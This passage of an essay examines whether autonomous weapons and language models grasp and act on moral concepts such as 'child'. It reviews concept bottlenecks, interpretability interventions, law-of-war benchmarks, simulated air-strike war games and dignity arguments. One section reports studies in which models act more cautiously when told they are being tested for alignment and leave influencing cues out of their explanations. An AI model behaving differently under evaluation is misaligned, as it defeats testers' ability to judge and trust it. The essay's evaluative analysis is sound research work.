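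An observer therefore has to make assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later worked out how ambiguous people's goals remain under the most common models of human choice, and how far people can depart from a model before it leads to false conclusions about those goals. A designer can use their results to gauge the ambiguity, but somebody still has to supply the assumptions. For Uruzgan, that means telling the system that the strike was an error.

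### Checking which concept does the work

The easiest check is to change one thing and see whether the system's decision changes. A tester could take a picture of an armed man, alter only his age, and see whether the system still attacks. This would immediately distinguish between the two rules from the 1,000 decisions, but only because the tester had thought of armed children. If the system spared the children, it might be responding to their height, so the tester would also have to try short adults and tall children.

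Engineers can also build the system so that the concepts are visible. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first predicts a short list of named concepts from the picture, and the second makes the decision from those predictions alone. People have to label each training picture with the concepts as well as the decision.

The scoring formula above could serve as the second part, with *c* at −2. Suppose the first part rates a figure 0.9 for "armed" and 0.1 for "child". The score is −1 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the system would attack. If an operator can see that the figure is a child and changes 0.1 to 1, the score falls to −1.2 and the system holds fire. The bottleneck does not ensure that training chooses the right value of *c*, but an engineer can read the value directly. If it is 0, childhood makes no difference to the decision, regardless of the test results.

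One known weakness of the method is *leakage*. When engineers train the two parts together, the first can pass extra information to the second through the concept scores. A score of 0.91 for "child" might come to mean a child in a street, and 0.93 a child near a military vehicle. The second part then responds to information the label doesn't cover, so an operator who corrects a score may cause unexpected effects.

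The first part can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept. All 300 armed people in the training data were adults, so it may learn to treat a weapon as strong evidence that someone is not a child. An armed child might then get only 0.2 for "child". The score would be −1 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the system would attack even though its designers had given childhood the right weight.

The most serious limitation is that someone has to write the list of concepts. Scharre's reasons for sparing the girl included her ignorance and the pressure on her. A clean bottleneck can take coercion into account only if "coerced" is on the list, which means somebody has already stated it. The method can therefore check only concepts that people have already named.

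For an ordinary network, researchers can look for the concept after training. They show the network many pictures of children and of adults, record the activity in one of its layers, and find the direction in which the two sets of recordings differ. This shows only that information about age is present, since a network can carry information it never uses. To test whether the network uses it, the researchers *intervene* by running the network on a picture of an armed adult, pushing the activity in the "child" direction, and watching the decision. If "attack" changes to "spare", then something in that direction affects what the network does. This is evidence of the kind of explanation Boghossian requires, in the sense that applies to calculators.

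Interventions can also mislead. If the children in the pictures were all short and unarmed, the direction may represent shortness or empty hands. Researchers can reduce this problem by using pictures of armed children and short adults, but the training data lacked such pictures. If they had been available, the engineers could have trained the network on them. A strong push can also put the network into a state that no real picture would produce, and its behavior then may have little to do with how it normally works. An unchanged decision is hard to interpret too, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may compensate.

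### Do people learn concepts any differently?

People also learn from a limited number of examples, and nobody concludes that they lack concepts. Schieman tells his son not to hit people. He cannot say exactly when hitting would be justified, but he still expects the boy to work it out over time. Kripke's puzzle was originally about human speakers. Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, but researchers found that they were smelling the paint.

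This reply shows that a lack of examples is not a decisive objection to machine learning, but people share more than examples. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result also applies to human observers. Because people often agree about each other's motives, the two infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. A boy who has been hit knows something about hitting that is not in the instruction. People also correct him whenever he misunderstands the rule, whereas Barman and colleagues note that a model under test faces only a fixed record of past judgements. Engineers can correct a weapon between missions, but its first mistake about an armed child may kill the child.

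Large models weaken the objection in another way. Schieman was describing networks that handle cases between their training examples well and cases beyond them badly, and already conceded that new abilities might appear as networks grew. A model trained on a vast range of text and images has training data that include news reports about armed children and arguments about what soldiers should do when they face them. It can distinguish "child" from "unarmed" before it sees the first of the 1,000 decisions, so it is much less likely to confuse the two than a network trained from scratch. The benefit of language guidance also supports this.

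The 1,000 decisions still do not determine *c*, however well the model recognises a child. Its earlier training may supply a sensible value, since most of what people write about killing children condemns it. Brown and Young's agents kept some of their early preferences through later training, and the same persistence would help here. But the earlier training also includes writing by lawyers who say that age is irrelevant, and the people who built the weapon may not know which writing had more effect on *c*.

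### Is compliance enough?

A commander may not care how the weapon reaches its decisions as long as they are lawful. Schieman has some sympathy with this view. If machines complied with the law of war more often than soldiers do, everyone in a war might be better off, whether or not the machines were following rules. He replies, in part, that both intent and conduct matter in criminal law. That reply seems weak if the weapon is only an instrument, because a court would then ask about the intent of the person who launched it.

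His better reply is that two weapons with identical clean records may treat the next armed child differently, because those records cover only past cases. Even a commander who wants nothing but compliance therefore needs to know which of the two is on the launcher. This difference is harmless only where the cases that would reveal it never arise. For example, it does not matter how a weapon that hunts submarines in the open sea would treat an armed child, because it will not encounter one.

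Legal compliance is also the wrong training objective for an unwritten norm. A weapon that shot the girl with the goats would have complied with the law, as Scharre reads it. Engineers who wanted the weapon to spare her would have to train it on decisions in which soldiers did less than the law allowed, and label those decisions as correct.

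## What do tests show about whether AI systems hold moral concepts and act on them?

Unlike a network trained only on combat records, a large language model has been trained on writing about armed children. Armed forces are starting to use such models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Pentagon contracts from mid-2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems that help with planning and, in some cases, targeting. Most tests so far have been of language models rather than weapons, because anyone can put a moral question to a language model in plain English.

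### Two early experiments

In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), Patrick Schramowski and colleagues used a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured how close a question such as "Should I kill people?" was to "Yes, I should" and to "No, I should not", and used the difference as a moral score. Killing people scored badly and killing time scored well, although nobody had given the program a rule about killing. Ordinary writing evidently contains enough of people's moral attitudes for software to recover some of them. But "people" and "time" are very different words, so a harder test would change what matters morally while keeping the wording almost the same.

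Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, did rather well on some tests of moral judgement. They trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, and it agreed with human judges on about 92 per cent of its test cases. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing a bear to please your child is wrong. Once it was online, however, users found a problem that the test score had not revealed, which was that adding a cheerful phrase could reverse its verdict. For example, it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". People in its training data had probably approved of most acts that make everybody happy, so Delphi learned to associate the phrase with approval.

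### Moral concepts inside language models

Researchers have since looked inside language models for the parts that produce a moral verdict. Such a part might respond to the moral content of a sentence, to any kind of good or bad conduct, or only to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tries to distinguish between these possibilities in 14 models.

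The researchers wrote pairs of short, nearly identical phrases, with one phrase in each pair describing a better thing than the other. "Comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child" form a moral pair. Other pairs differ in prudence, manners, taste or quality of reasoning, and some describe things or situations rather than anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing what the researchers expected, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers then intervened in the models, for example by copying the activity produced by one phrase into a model's processing of the other to see whether its verdict changed.

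Liga and colleagues found ten components in each model that clearly affected how it judged conduct. On 400 everyday scenarios from an existing set of moral questions, removing these components reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent. Removing ten random components reduced it by only 1 to 3 per cent. But removing the same ten had just as large an effect when the model judged a rude remark or a risky shortcut. The models could tell morality, manners and prudence apart. When asked which of these distinguished a better action from a worse one, they agreed with human raters 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But this knowledge had little influence on their verdicts. Removing or swapping the signal that marked a pair of actions as moral reduced the preference for the better one by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models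 tested this way.

A designer might worry that a model built like this would treat shooting a child and wasting a missile as different amounts of the same badness. It could still have moral concepts, since psychologists disagree about whether even people have a separate mechanism for moral judgement. But this design makes it harder to check a model by looking for its "moral" part. Many features that looked moral in an earlier search turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally".

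Other experiments have changed a model's choices by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) reports that adding a direction linked to past moral behaviour led to more moral choices, and subtracting it led to more self-serving ones, in seven of eight models. On a different set of stories, the same directions had both effects in only five of the eight. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found that pushing a Qwen model along directions for rule-based and consequence-based thinking shifted its answers about as much as rewriting the question did. Changing the moral information inside these models changes their answers, so they do more than store it. Neither study tested decisions about killing in war.

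### Knowing the law of war and acting on it

The easiest military test is to ask a model for help with something plainly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused more than 98 per cent.

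Other tests are closer to a written exam. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. In one question, an attack on a valuable target will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model has to identify what limits the attack. The right answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. The best models, including GPT-4o, got 95.4 per cent right on average, and the weakest in the published table got 81.1 per cent. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise the rules but not decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

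Drinkall tested how language models act in simulated crises involving air strikes. Each simulation had six fictional countries, and one model made the decisions for all six. On each of 14 turns, every country could choose three actions from a menu of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. The other 15 ranged from messages to cyber operations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

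Drinkall used four measures. Two count the strikes on civilian and on dual-use targets. The other two estimate how many civilians the chosen strikes would kill, on average and at worst. Each type of target has a fixed death toll based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
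|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | About 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.43 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region. The expected number of deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the last five. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, so the third column is harder to judge than the other two.

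If all six countries used their three actions on every turn, a run would contain 252 actions, and choosing them at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four, so the models had clearly learned to avoid hospitals and refugee camps. But the strikes they did make were concentrated in certain runs. Dividing the average number of civilian strikes by the share of runs that had any gives about five per affected run for each model, so the restraint seems to have broken down in some crises and held in others. That is a bad pattern for a weapon, because a test that happened to include only runs without civilian strikes would miss it.

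The menu in this simulation labelled hospitals as hospitals, so a model that chose to strike one cannot have mistaken it for something else. The model could have been role-playing, since some countries had profiles resembling aggressive states. Drinkall also points out that a menu full of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that nobody gave human players the same crisis. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether the models were worse than officers would have been.

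Even so, GPT-4o refused nearly all the openly unlawful requests and did very well in the exam, but still struck civilian targets in about a third of its simulated crises. The researchers may have tested different versions of the model, and a run counts toward that third if even one of its 252 choices was a civilian strike. But high scores for refusing requests and recognising rules were not enough to predict what it would do over a long series of decisions.

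*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Each model acted as a commander and wrote a plan. Military lawyers turned the law into checklists, three language models applied the checklists to the plan, and the majority decided the score. Compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The three judges were themselves among the four highest-scoring models. In a check on 27 scenarios, judges with the checklists agreed with human experts about 89 per cent of the time, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

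The small models' low scores matter for weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a large model in a data centre and has to use whatever fits on board. The three small models in *WARBENCH* sometimes approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing them to save memory made this worse. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, and the model still took about 17 seconds per decision, against the test's target of five.

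Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because a model fails to identify a legal limit that applies, since the models that mentioned more of the limits also complied with more of them. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because larger models tend to do better at both. Asking models to reason step by step before deciding raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, and the models then wrote out checks such as whether the target was a protected site. These results support the conclusion somewhat better.

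The models also made worse decisions when information was missing. When 60 per cent of the sentences in a scenario were removed, Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.52. The models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the troop numbers. The score measures tactics, not compliance with the law, but ignoring gaps in information is also dangerous for civilians, because commanders often lack the facts that would protect them.

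### How DARPA's contractors measure ethical difficulty

DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to test autonomous weapons themselves, but does not build weapons. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), requests numerical measures of how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a particular system is to act ethically in it. By December 2024, DARPA had hired seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales (DARPA 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that they did not know whether what they were trying to do was "even possible".

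The contractors start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle into attributes, then into values, actions and behaviours, and finally into things a computer can record. One contractor, CoVar, represents situations and the commander's intentions as networks of linked facts and uses them to produce a difficulty rating, according to 24/7 Space News.

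Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed published result in *REBAR*. They credit DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but Kitware is one of the organisations behind the work, and the method uses ASIMOV's terms. They broke the five principles down into 135 measurable "observables", such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle, and ran a simulated drone through 215 versions of a search mission.

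Each observable has a table that converts conditions into a difficulty from 0 to 100. In the published example, which is about recognising vehicles, the table rates the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the lowest of the four ratings is the difficulty. A flight in slight fog and very light rain gets a 20, which is the rating for the rain. The lowest rating is used so that passing a test does not earn credit for conditions that were not hard, but a flight in thick fog and very light rain also gets a 20.

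This example measures "ethical" difficulty by how hard it is to see. The girl with the goats on a dry, clear morning would be one of the easiest cases in such a table. Other tables can include other factors, and the mission tests varied how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. But DARPA wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects, and this example is much closer to measuring detection.

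The scoring can also mislead a buyer who looks only at the score into preferring a system that failed a test over one that passed them all. Suppose a system faces three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, its score is 30, the lowest difficulty it passed, with a "confidence" of 100 per cent. If it fails only the easiest, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67 per cent.

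The drone's results are nevertheless the most useful in this area. It recognised civilians and enemy vehicles well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that had bystanders nearby, even in the easiest conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely. The drone could apply the label "civilian" and would have passed a test of recognition alone, but the label had too little effect on what it did. Testers using *REBAR* can also replace the drone's vision with perfect information, which helps them tell whether a failure came from the camera or from the decision.

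Someone also has to combine the measurements. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, tried to do this without asking a person to set the weights each time. They work at the University of New South Wales, and the US Department of Defense funded part of the research. Their example compares two kinds of situation in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting the army's own forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. One method, based on how much each score varies between simulations, gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46:

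- First situation: 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94
- Second situation: 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.92

The first situation scores higher. Another method compares the variation with an expert's expectations and gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93. With these weights, the second situation scores much higher, at about 9.9 compared with 4.8 for the first.

Neither method measures moral importance. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties were high in every simulation, they should get less weight because they would help less in telling the options apart. That makes sense for sorting options, but a commander who learned that every option would kill many civilians should worry more about casualties. Akay and colleagues assume that a person has already built the importance of each value into its scale, so the formula cannot correct a bad moral judgement made there.

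### Models that know they are being tested

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) checked this for the decision to start a war. Twenty models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, played a national leader and rated their willingness to attack from 0 to 100. In each scenario, the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were each either low or high, and every model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

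With that sentence, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 once it was added. Civilian deaths ranked higher mainly because the chance of success counted for less, and their own average effect hardly changed after adjusting for the lower ratings.

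The experiment tested decisions to start wars rather than choices of targets, and the models were told about the test. Models may also detect a test without being told, since earlier research that Chupilkin cites found that they can recognise when a prompt resembles an evaluation. Detecting a test does not always change behaviour, as Drinkall's models chose civilian targets even though a six-country war game with a fixed menu is obviously artificial. But if detection can have an effect similar to that of Chupilkin's sentence, a good score may partly reflect the model's response to being tested. The model's explanation may not reveal this, because other work that Chupilkin cites found that models can leave out the cues that affected an answer.

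A model trained on thousands of simulated wars might also make the opposite mistake, treating a real war as another simulation and the people it detects as part of an exercise.

### Would we ask for more from a person?

A defender of these systems can fairly reply that we judge whether a soldier has the concept of a child by behavior alone. If a recruit consistently treats children differently from adults in new cases, even when the details change, we say the recruit knows what a child is. It would be arbitrary to demand better evidence from a machine that behaved just as consistently.

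I think this reply is right to require consistency in new cases, but the published results are weakest there. Delphi could be prompted to approve of genocide, GPT-4o's behaviour did not match its exam results, and one sentence changed the judgements of all 20 models in Chupilkin's study. Many of these models are old by late 2026, and the newest ones may be far more consistent, but that would have to be tested.

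Chupilkin's method would be a good way to test whether a model acts on moral concepts. A tester could describe a person on a mountainside and vary four facts: whether the person is a child, is armed, is acting under threat, and is reporting the soldiers' position. That makes 16 scenarios, which the tester could reword and repeat without mentioning a test. If the model's answers never depended on whether the person was acting under threat, they would not reflect one of Scharre's reasons for sparing the girl, even if the model could write well about coercion.

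Even perfect answers to written scenarios would not show that a system can do all we expect of the recruit, who has to recognise the child as well as decide what to do. The scenarios already contain the words "child" and "armed", whereas a weapon has to apply those words to sensor data, which raises the problems of grounding. Suppose camera software correctly labels 95 of every 100 children, and a language model spares 95 per cent of the people labelled "child". Only about 90 of the 100 children would be both recognised and spared. To find out how a weapon treats children, an army would have to test the camera and the decision together, on scenes without written descriptions.

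## Can a machine respect human dignity?

Suppose an army tests a weapon's camera and decision-making together, and the weapon passes every test. It recognises every child, every surrender and every red cross, and it never attacks anyone whom the law protects. Some critics would still object when it killed a lawful target, because they think a machine that kills a person violates that person's dignity. Better engineering cannot remove this objection, so the best way to judge it is to assume that the weapon works perfectly.

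A soldier who volunteered for his country's army is standing guard in a trench, armed and in uniform. In one case, an officer watches him through a drone's camera and fires a missile. In another, an officer launched an autonomous drone an hour earlier to attack enemy soldiers along that stretch of trench, and it finds him and fires a missile. He dies in the same way at the same moment in both cases. Anyone who objects only to the autonomous drone's attack has to explain what makes it wrong when the officer's is not.

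### Two meanings of dignity

Dignity can mean a limit on what people may do to one another. The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity", including humiliating and degrading treatment. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports that the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher reduces dignity to a short list of basic rights, among them the right not to be severely humiliated and the right to relief from suffering. Many weapons bans, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, protect dignity in this sense because they concern what a weapon does to its victims.

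A designer could write much of this down as constraints. The weapon would never carry a blinding laser, would stop firing at anyone who is down, and would leave the dead alone. Like all rules, these have doubtful cases, but a machine might follow them better than some soldiers do, since it has no wish to humiliate anyone.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which grew out of a 2017 meeting of experts, describes the concern that dignity also depends on how the decision to kill was made. On this view, a lawful target can suffer an indignity even if the weapon's effects are no worse than a rifle's. Only dignity in this sense could distinguish the guard's two deaths, because the missile does the same thing to him in both.

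### Deciding in advance

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates "Can they do it?" from "Should they do it?" Heyns, a law professor who had reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, suggests a kind of Turing test for the first question. Experts would compare the results of attacks by machines and by people. If the machines consistently did as well or better, the answer would be yes, but Heyns thinks they still should not do it.

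The main reason is that somebody has decided on the killing in advance and in the abstract. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature rules that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Such laws are widely thought to violate the right to life, because a judge must be free to consider the particular person and choose another sentence. An autonomous weapon likewise responds to a type of situation. It also has no life to lose and does not understand what it is taking. The guard may lawfully be killed, but Heyns argues that he keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity.

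A difference between the judge's task and the officer's weakens the comparison. A judge sentencing a murderer may find facts that bear on the sentence, such as provocation. The law of war does not require an officer to look for similar facts about an enemy soldier, who is a target because he belongs to the enemy's army. The officer watching the guard through the camera could fire without learning anything more about him.

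That officer could also decide not to fire. The ICRC points out that a person can spare a lawful target for wider ethical reasons, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks when the signature matches. The girl with the goats survived because soldiers had that choice. The guard would lose a chance of mercy if the drone found him first, but he had no right to mercy, and he would have had no chance of it against artillery either.

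Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology who helped found a campaign group against robot weapons, takes a stricter position in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He holds that nobody may take a life without an informed and considered human decision about that life, in each use of force. He argues by comparison with courts, where due process gives people the right to question a rule and whether it fits their case, and to have a human being consider what they say. He concludes that a machine would not be an acceptable judge however well it performed, and applies the same principle to killing.

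Pressing a button is not enough to meet this standard. Asaro also requires that the person have enough time, training and information to make a real decision, and that someone be accountable for it. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would not have met this standard, although no autonomous weapon was involved. Heyns requires only that humans deliberate somewhere in the process, not necessarily about every release of force. An officer who had studied the trench carefully before launching the drone might meet Heyns's standard, but not Asaro's.

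For both, it is also hard to say when a person has handed over the decision. The ICRC compares launching an autonomous weapon with laying a landmine, because the person who lays a mine does not know who will step on it. Some people in the debate doubt there is a clear point at which the decision passes from the person to the machine.

### Do soldiers weigh each killing?

In Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, adapted from testimony to a UN meeting, the philosopher Patrick Lin points out that nobody requires soldiers to consider the gravity of killing each time they pull a trigger. He thinks very few reflect on the hopes and fears of the person they are shooting at. The rest ask at most whether the target is legal, and some act out of hatred. If respect requires reflection, much ordinary killing in war is disrespectful too.

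Asaro answers that people's poor decisions under pressure are no reason to lower the standard. An army can train soldiers to think harder, and can blame those who do not. Lin accepts that a soldier could at least act for the right reasons, while a robot cannot act for any reasons. But he suspects that asking a robot to be considerate is therefore a "category mistake". We do not ask this of a bullet or a guided missile, because it has no capacity for it.

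That is a good reply if the robot is like the bullet. The critics think the robot is different, because a bullet does not pick out the person it hits. So the two sides disagree about respect because they disagree about who kills the guard.

### Who is the killer?

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay on the limits of killing in war. Nagel argued that when we intentionally do something to someone, even in combat, we must direct it at him as a person, and he should be able to recognise that it is directed at him. A soldier who shoots a man because the man is shooting at him still treats him as a person. Sparrow infers that this relationship is missing when a machine selects the target, because in a sense nobody has decided whether the person should live or die.

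Sparrow then raises the main objection, that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launched it is the killer, and the relationship that matters is between the officer and the guard. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there. When a soldier lays a mine, it isn't yet settled who its victim will be. If such attacks are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why launching the drone would not be.

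A machine that was a full moral agent would not help the argument either, because it could itself respect the guard. The argument works only if the machine is independent enough to break the connection between the officer and the guard, but not enough of an agent to take the officer's place. Sparrow thinks that praise for robots' ability to make complex decisions makes this description more plausible, but accepts that at least some planned weapons will probably have no agency at all.

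For those weapons, Sparrow relies on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no pain, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. An opinion survey found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, which Sparrow interprets as a widespread belief that killing people this way treats them like vermin. Defenders of the weapons reply that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a helicopter, a piloted drone or an autonomous one. Sparrow answers that the officer's means of killing is the whole system, not just the missile. This at least explains how two physically identical deaths could differ morally.

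But the argument now depends on public opinion. Lin warns in Defense One that vague revulsion, which he calls the "yuck" factor, once counted against organ transplants and blood transfusions. If armies used autonomous drones for thirty years and people stopped finding it degrading, the practice would no longer express what Sparrow says it does. Such a wrong can be a reason to object today, but it does not hold for every possible machine in every society.

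Nagel's essay may not support the conclusion. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think it is mainly about why the victim is attacked. An attack respects a soldier if it targets him for something he chose, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnic group or just for being in the area. A drone that never made a mistake would meet that condition better than most weapons.

### Acting for the right reasons

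Purves and colleagues focus on the killer's motives. They imagine a racist who wants to murder members of an ethnic group. When an army drawn from that group invades his country, he joins up and kills as many of its soldiers as he can. He fights for a just cause and breaks no rule about whom he may attack, yet what he does seems wrong because he kills for the wrong reasons. Christian writers on just war from Augustine onwards also cared about a soldier's inner attitude.

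Purves and colleagues add the example of a sociopath, because the racist example might seem to favour machines, which hate no one. The sociopath follows the rules exactly and takes no pleasure in killing, but he does not see another person's suffering as a reason against anything. Many people would still be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited thousands of men like him, and an autonomous weapon resembles him more than it resembles the racist. Purves and colleagues think that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, and that a machine has none of these.

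The example explains some of the unease, but it is less clear that it shows anyone being wronged. If a surgeon saves your life only for the fee, you may think less of the surgeon, but the surgeon has not wronged you. Likewise, the guard in the trench might have no complaint about his killer's motives. The officer who launched the drone may have had an excellent reason, such as stopping an attack on a town. The machine's lack of reasons matters only if the machine, rather than the officer, does the killing.

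Oddly, the argument is an objection to a landmine with sensors that let it spare civilians, but not to an old-fashioned one. The mine with sensors would choose its victims without the right reasons, whereas the old one chooses nobody. Purves and colleagues accept this result, though they think the civilians spared count in the improved mine's favour.

### What soldiers owe one another

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to identify who is wronged by the use of autonomous weapons. They begin with the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to attack each other. Everyone normally has a right not to be attacked, but they argue that people who volunteer as soldiers can be understood to give up part of this right. Volunteers give it up only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return they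 gain permission to attack those soldiers. Without such an arrangement, neither army could protect its own people without wronging the other side's soldiers.

Only someone who can have duties can receive this kind of permission. That person has to see moral rules as different from the rules of a game and understand what another life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think people learn this partly from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine might behave exactly as a good soldier would without understanding what a life is worth. The guard has therefore not given the machine permission to attack him, and the officer cannot pass on a permission that the guard gave only to people. Similarly, an accountant may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm, and an executive may not let a seven-year-old daughter take over a negotiation.

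This account explains most clearly what is still wrong when the machine makes no mistakes. The officer who launched the drone violated the guard's right not to be attacked. If the guard had survived, he could reasonably have resented that officer, but not the one who watched him through the camera and fired. The account also meets Lin's objection, because it relies on the soldier's capacity for moral reflection, even if he seldom uses it.

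The account also applies to child soldiers. Skerker and colleagues say that an army of children, like an army of trained dogs, would wrong its enemies, since children cannot bear the duties of soldiers. By the same reasoning, a small child cannot have given up her right not to be attacked. The arrangement between soldiers would then permit neither a person nor a machine to shoot the girl with the goats. Any justification would need another basis, such as self-defence.

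A critic can put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If a machine can follow the moral rules of war, including proportionality, it must understand the value of life and can receive the permission after all. If it cannot follow them, it is only a weapon, and the officer does the killing. Skerker and colleagues answer the first half by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A soldier can get the facts wrong by taking a camera for a gun, react too slowly, or misjudge what matters. A machine that made far fewer mistakes of the first two kinds might follow the rules as well as a soldier does without understanding why they matter. This reply is convincing for a machine that only matches soldiers. It is harder to apply to a machine that also never made a moral mistake, where they can only insist that perfect imitation is not enough.

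On the other half of the dilemma, they concede that a crude autonomous weapon is just the officer's means of killing, and that its victims have no special complaint. So a simple drone that could not tell a guard from a farmer would not wrong the guard in this way, but a much better drone would. It is strange that the officer should lose permission to attack soldiers because the weapon has become better at identifying them.

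The inference that a drone is the attacker because it sorts the targets also needs more support than it gets. An accountant who runs a client's papers through software has not handed them to another firm, however clever the software is. The officer chose to kill soldiers in that trench, and the drone has no purpose of its own to replace the officer's. Skerker and colleagues reply that the drone singles out the guard and the officer does not. They are right, but the same is true of a mine and the officer who lays it.

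Their starting point is also disputed. McMahan, among others, denies that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have the same right to kill as those resisting them. Skerker and colleagues make their argument for volunteers and leave aside the more complicated case for conscripts, though many soldiers are conscripts. They don't claim to have proved the traditional view right, only that it explains why many people find these weapons repugnant. One of the three admits to not sharing the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

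### Other weapons and other indignities

Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, thinks dignity is a poor main argument for the ban. People use the word for something nobody can lose, something torturers take away, high rank, and admirable conduct. In some of these senses, autonomous weapons clearly violate dignity, but so do other weapons. If all killing in war is undignified, so is killing with a rifle, and piloted drones and chemical weapons also cause terror and suffering. Only the claim that a machine cannot value the life it takes applies specifically to autonomous weapons.

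Sharkey prefers to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters or understand what people intend. The perfect weapon would not have these faults, but Sharkey sees no good reason to expect such a weapon, so this is a sensible argument to use when deciding what to do about real ones. It leaves open whether anything would be wrong with a machine that had no such faults. The ambiguity of "dignity" also does not prove that every argument using the word fails. Skerker and colleagues' argument, for instance, could be stated entirely in terms of rights.

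In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) argues that dignity can sometimes require autonomous weapons. Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only troops available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has machines that distinguish civilians from soldiers very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of civilians. Even if a disciplined company were available too, Kahn thinks the officer should choose the machines if they would be more accurate, unless there is some strong reason against it.

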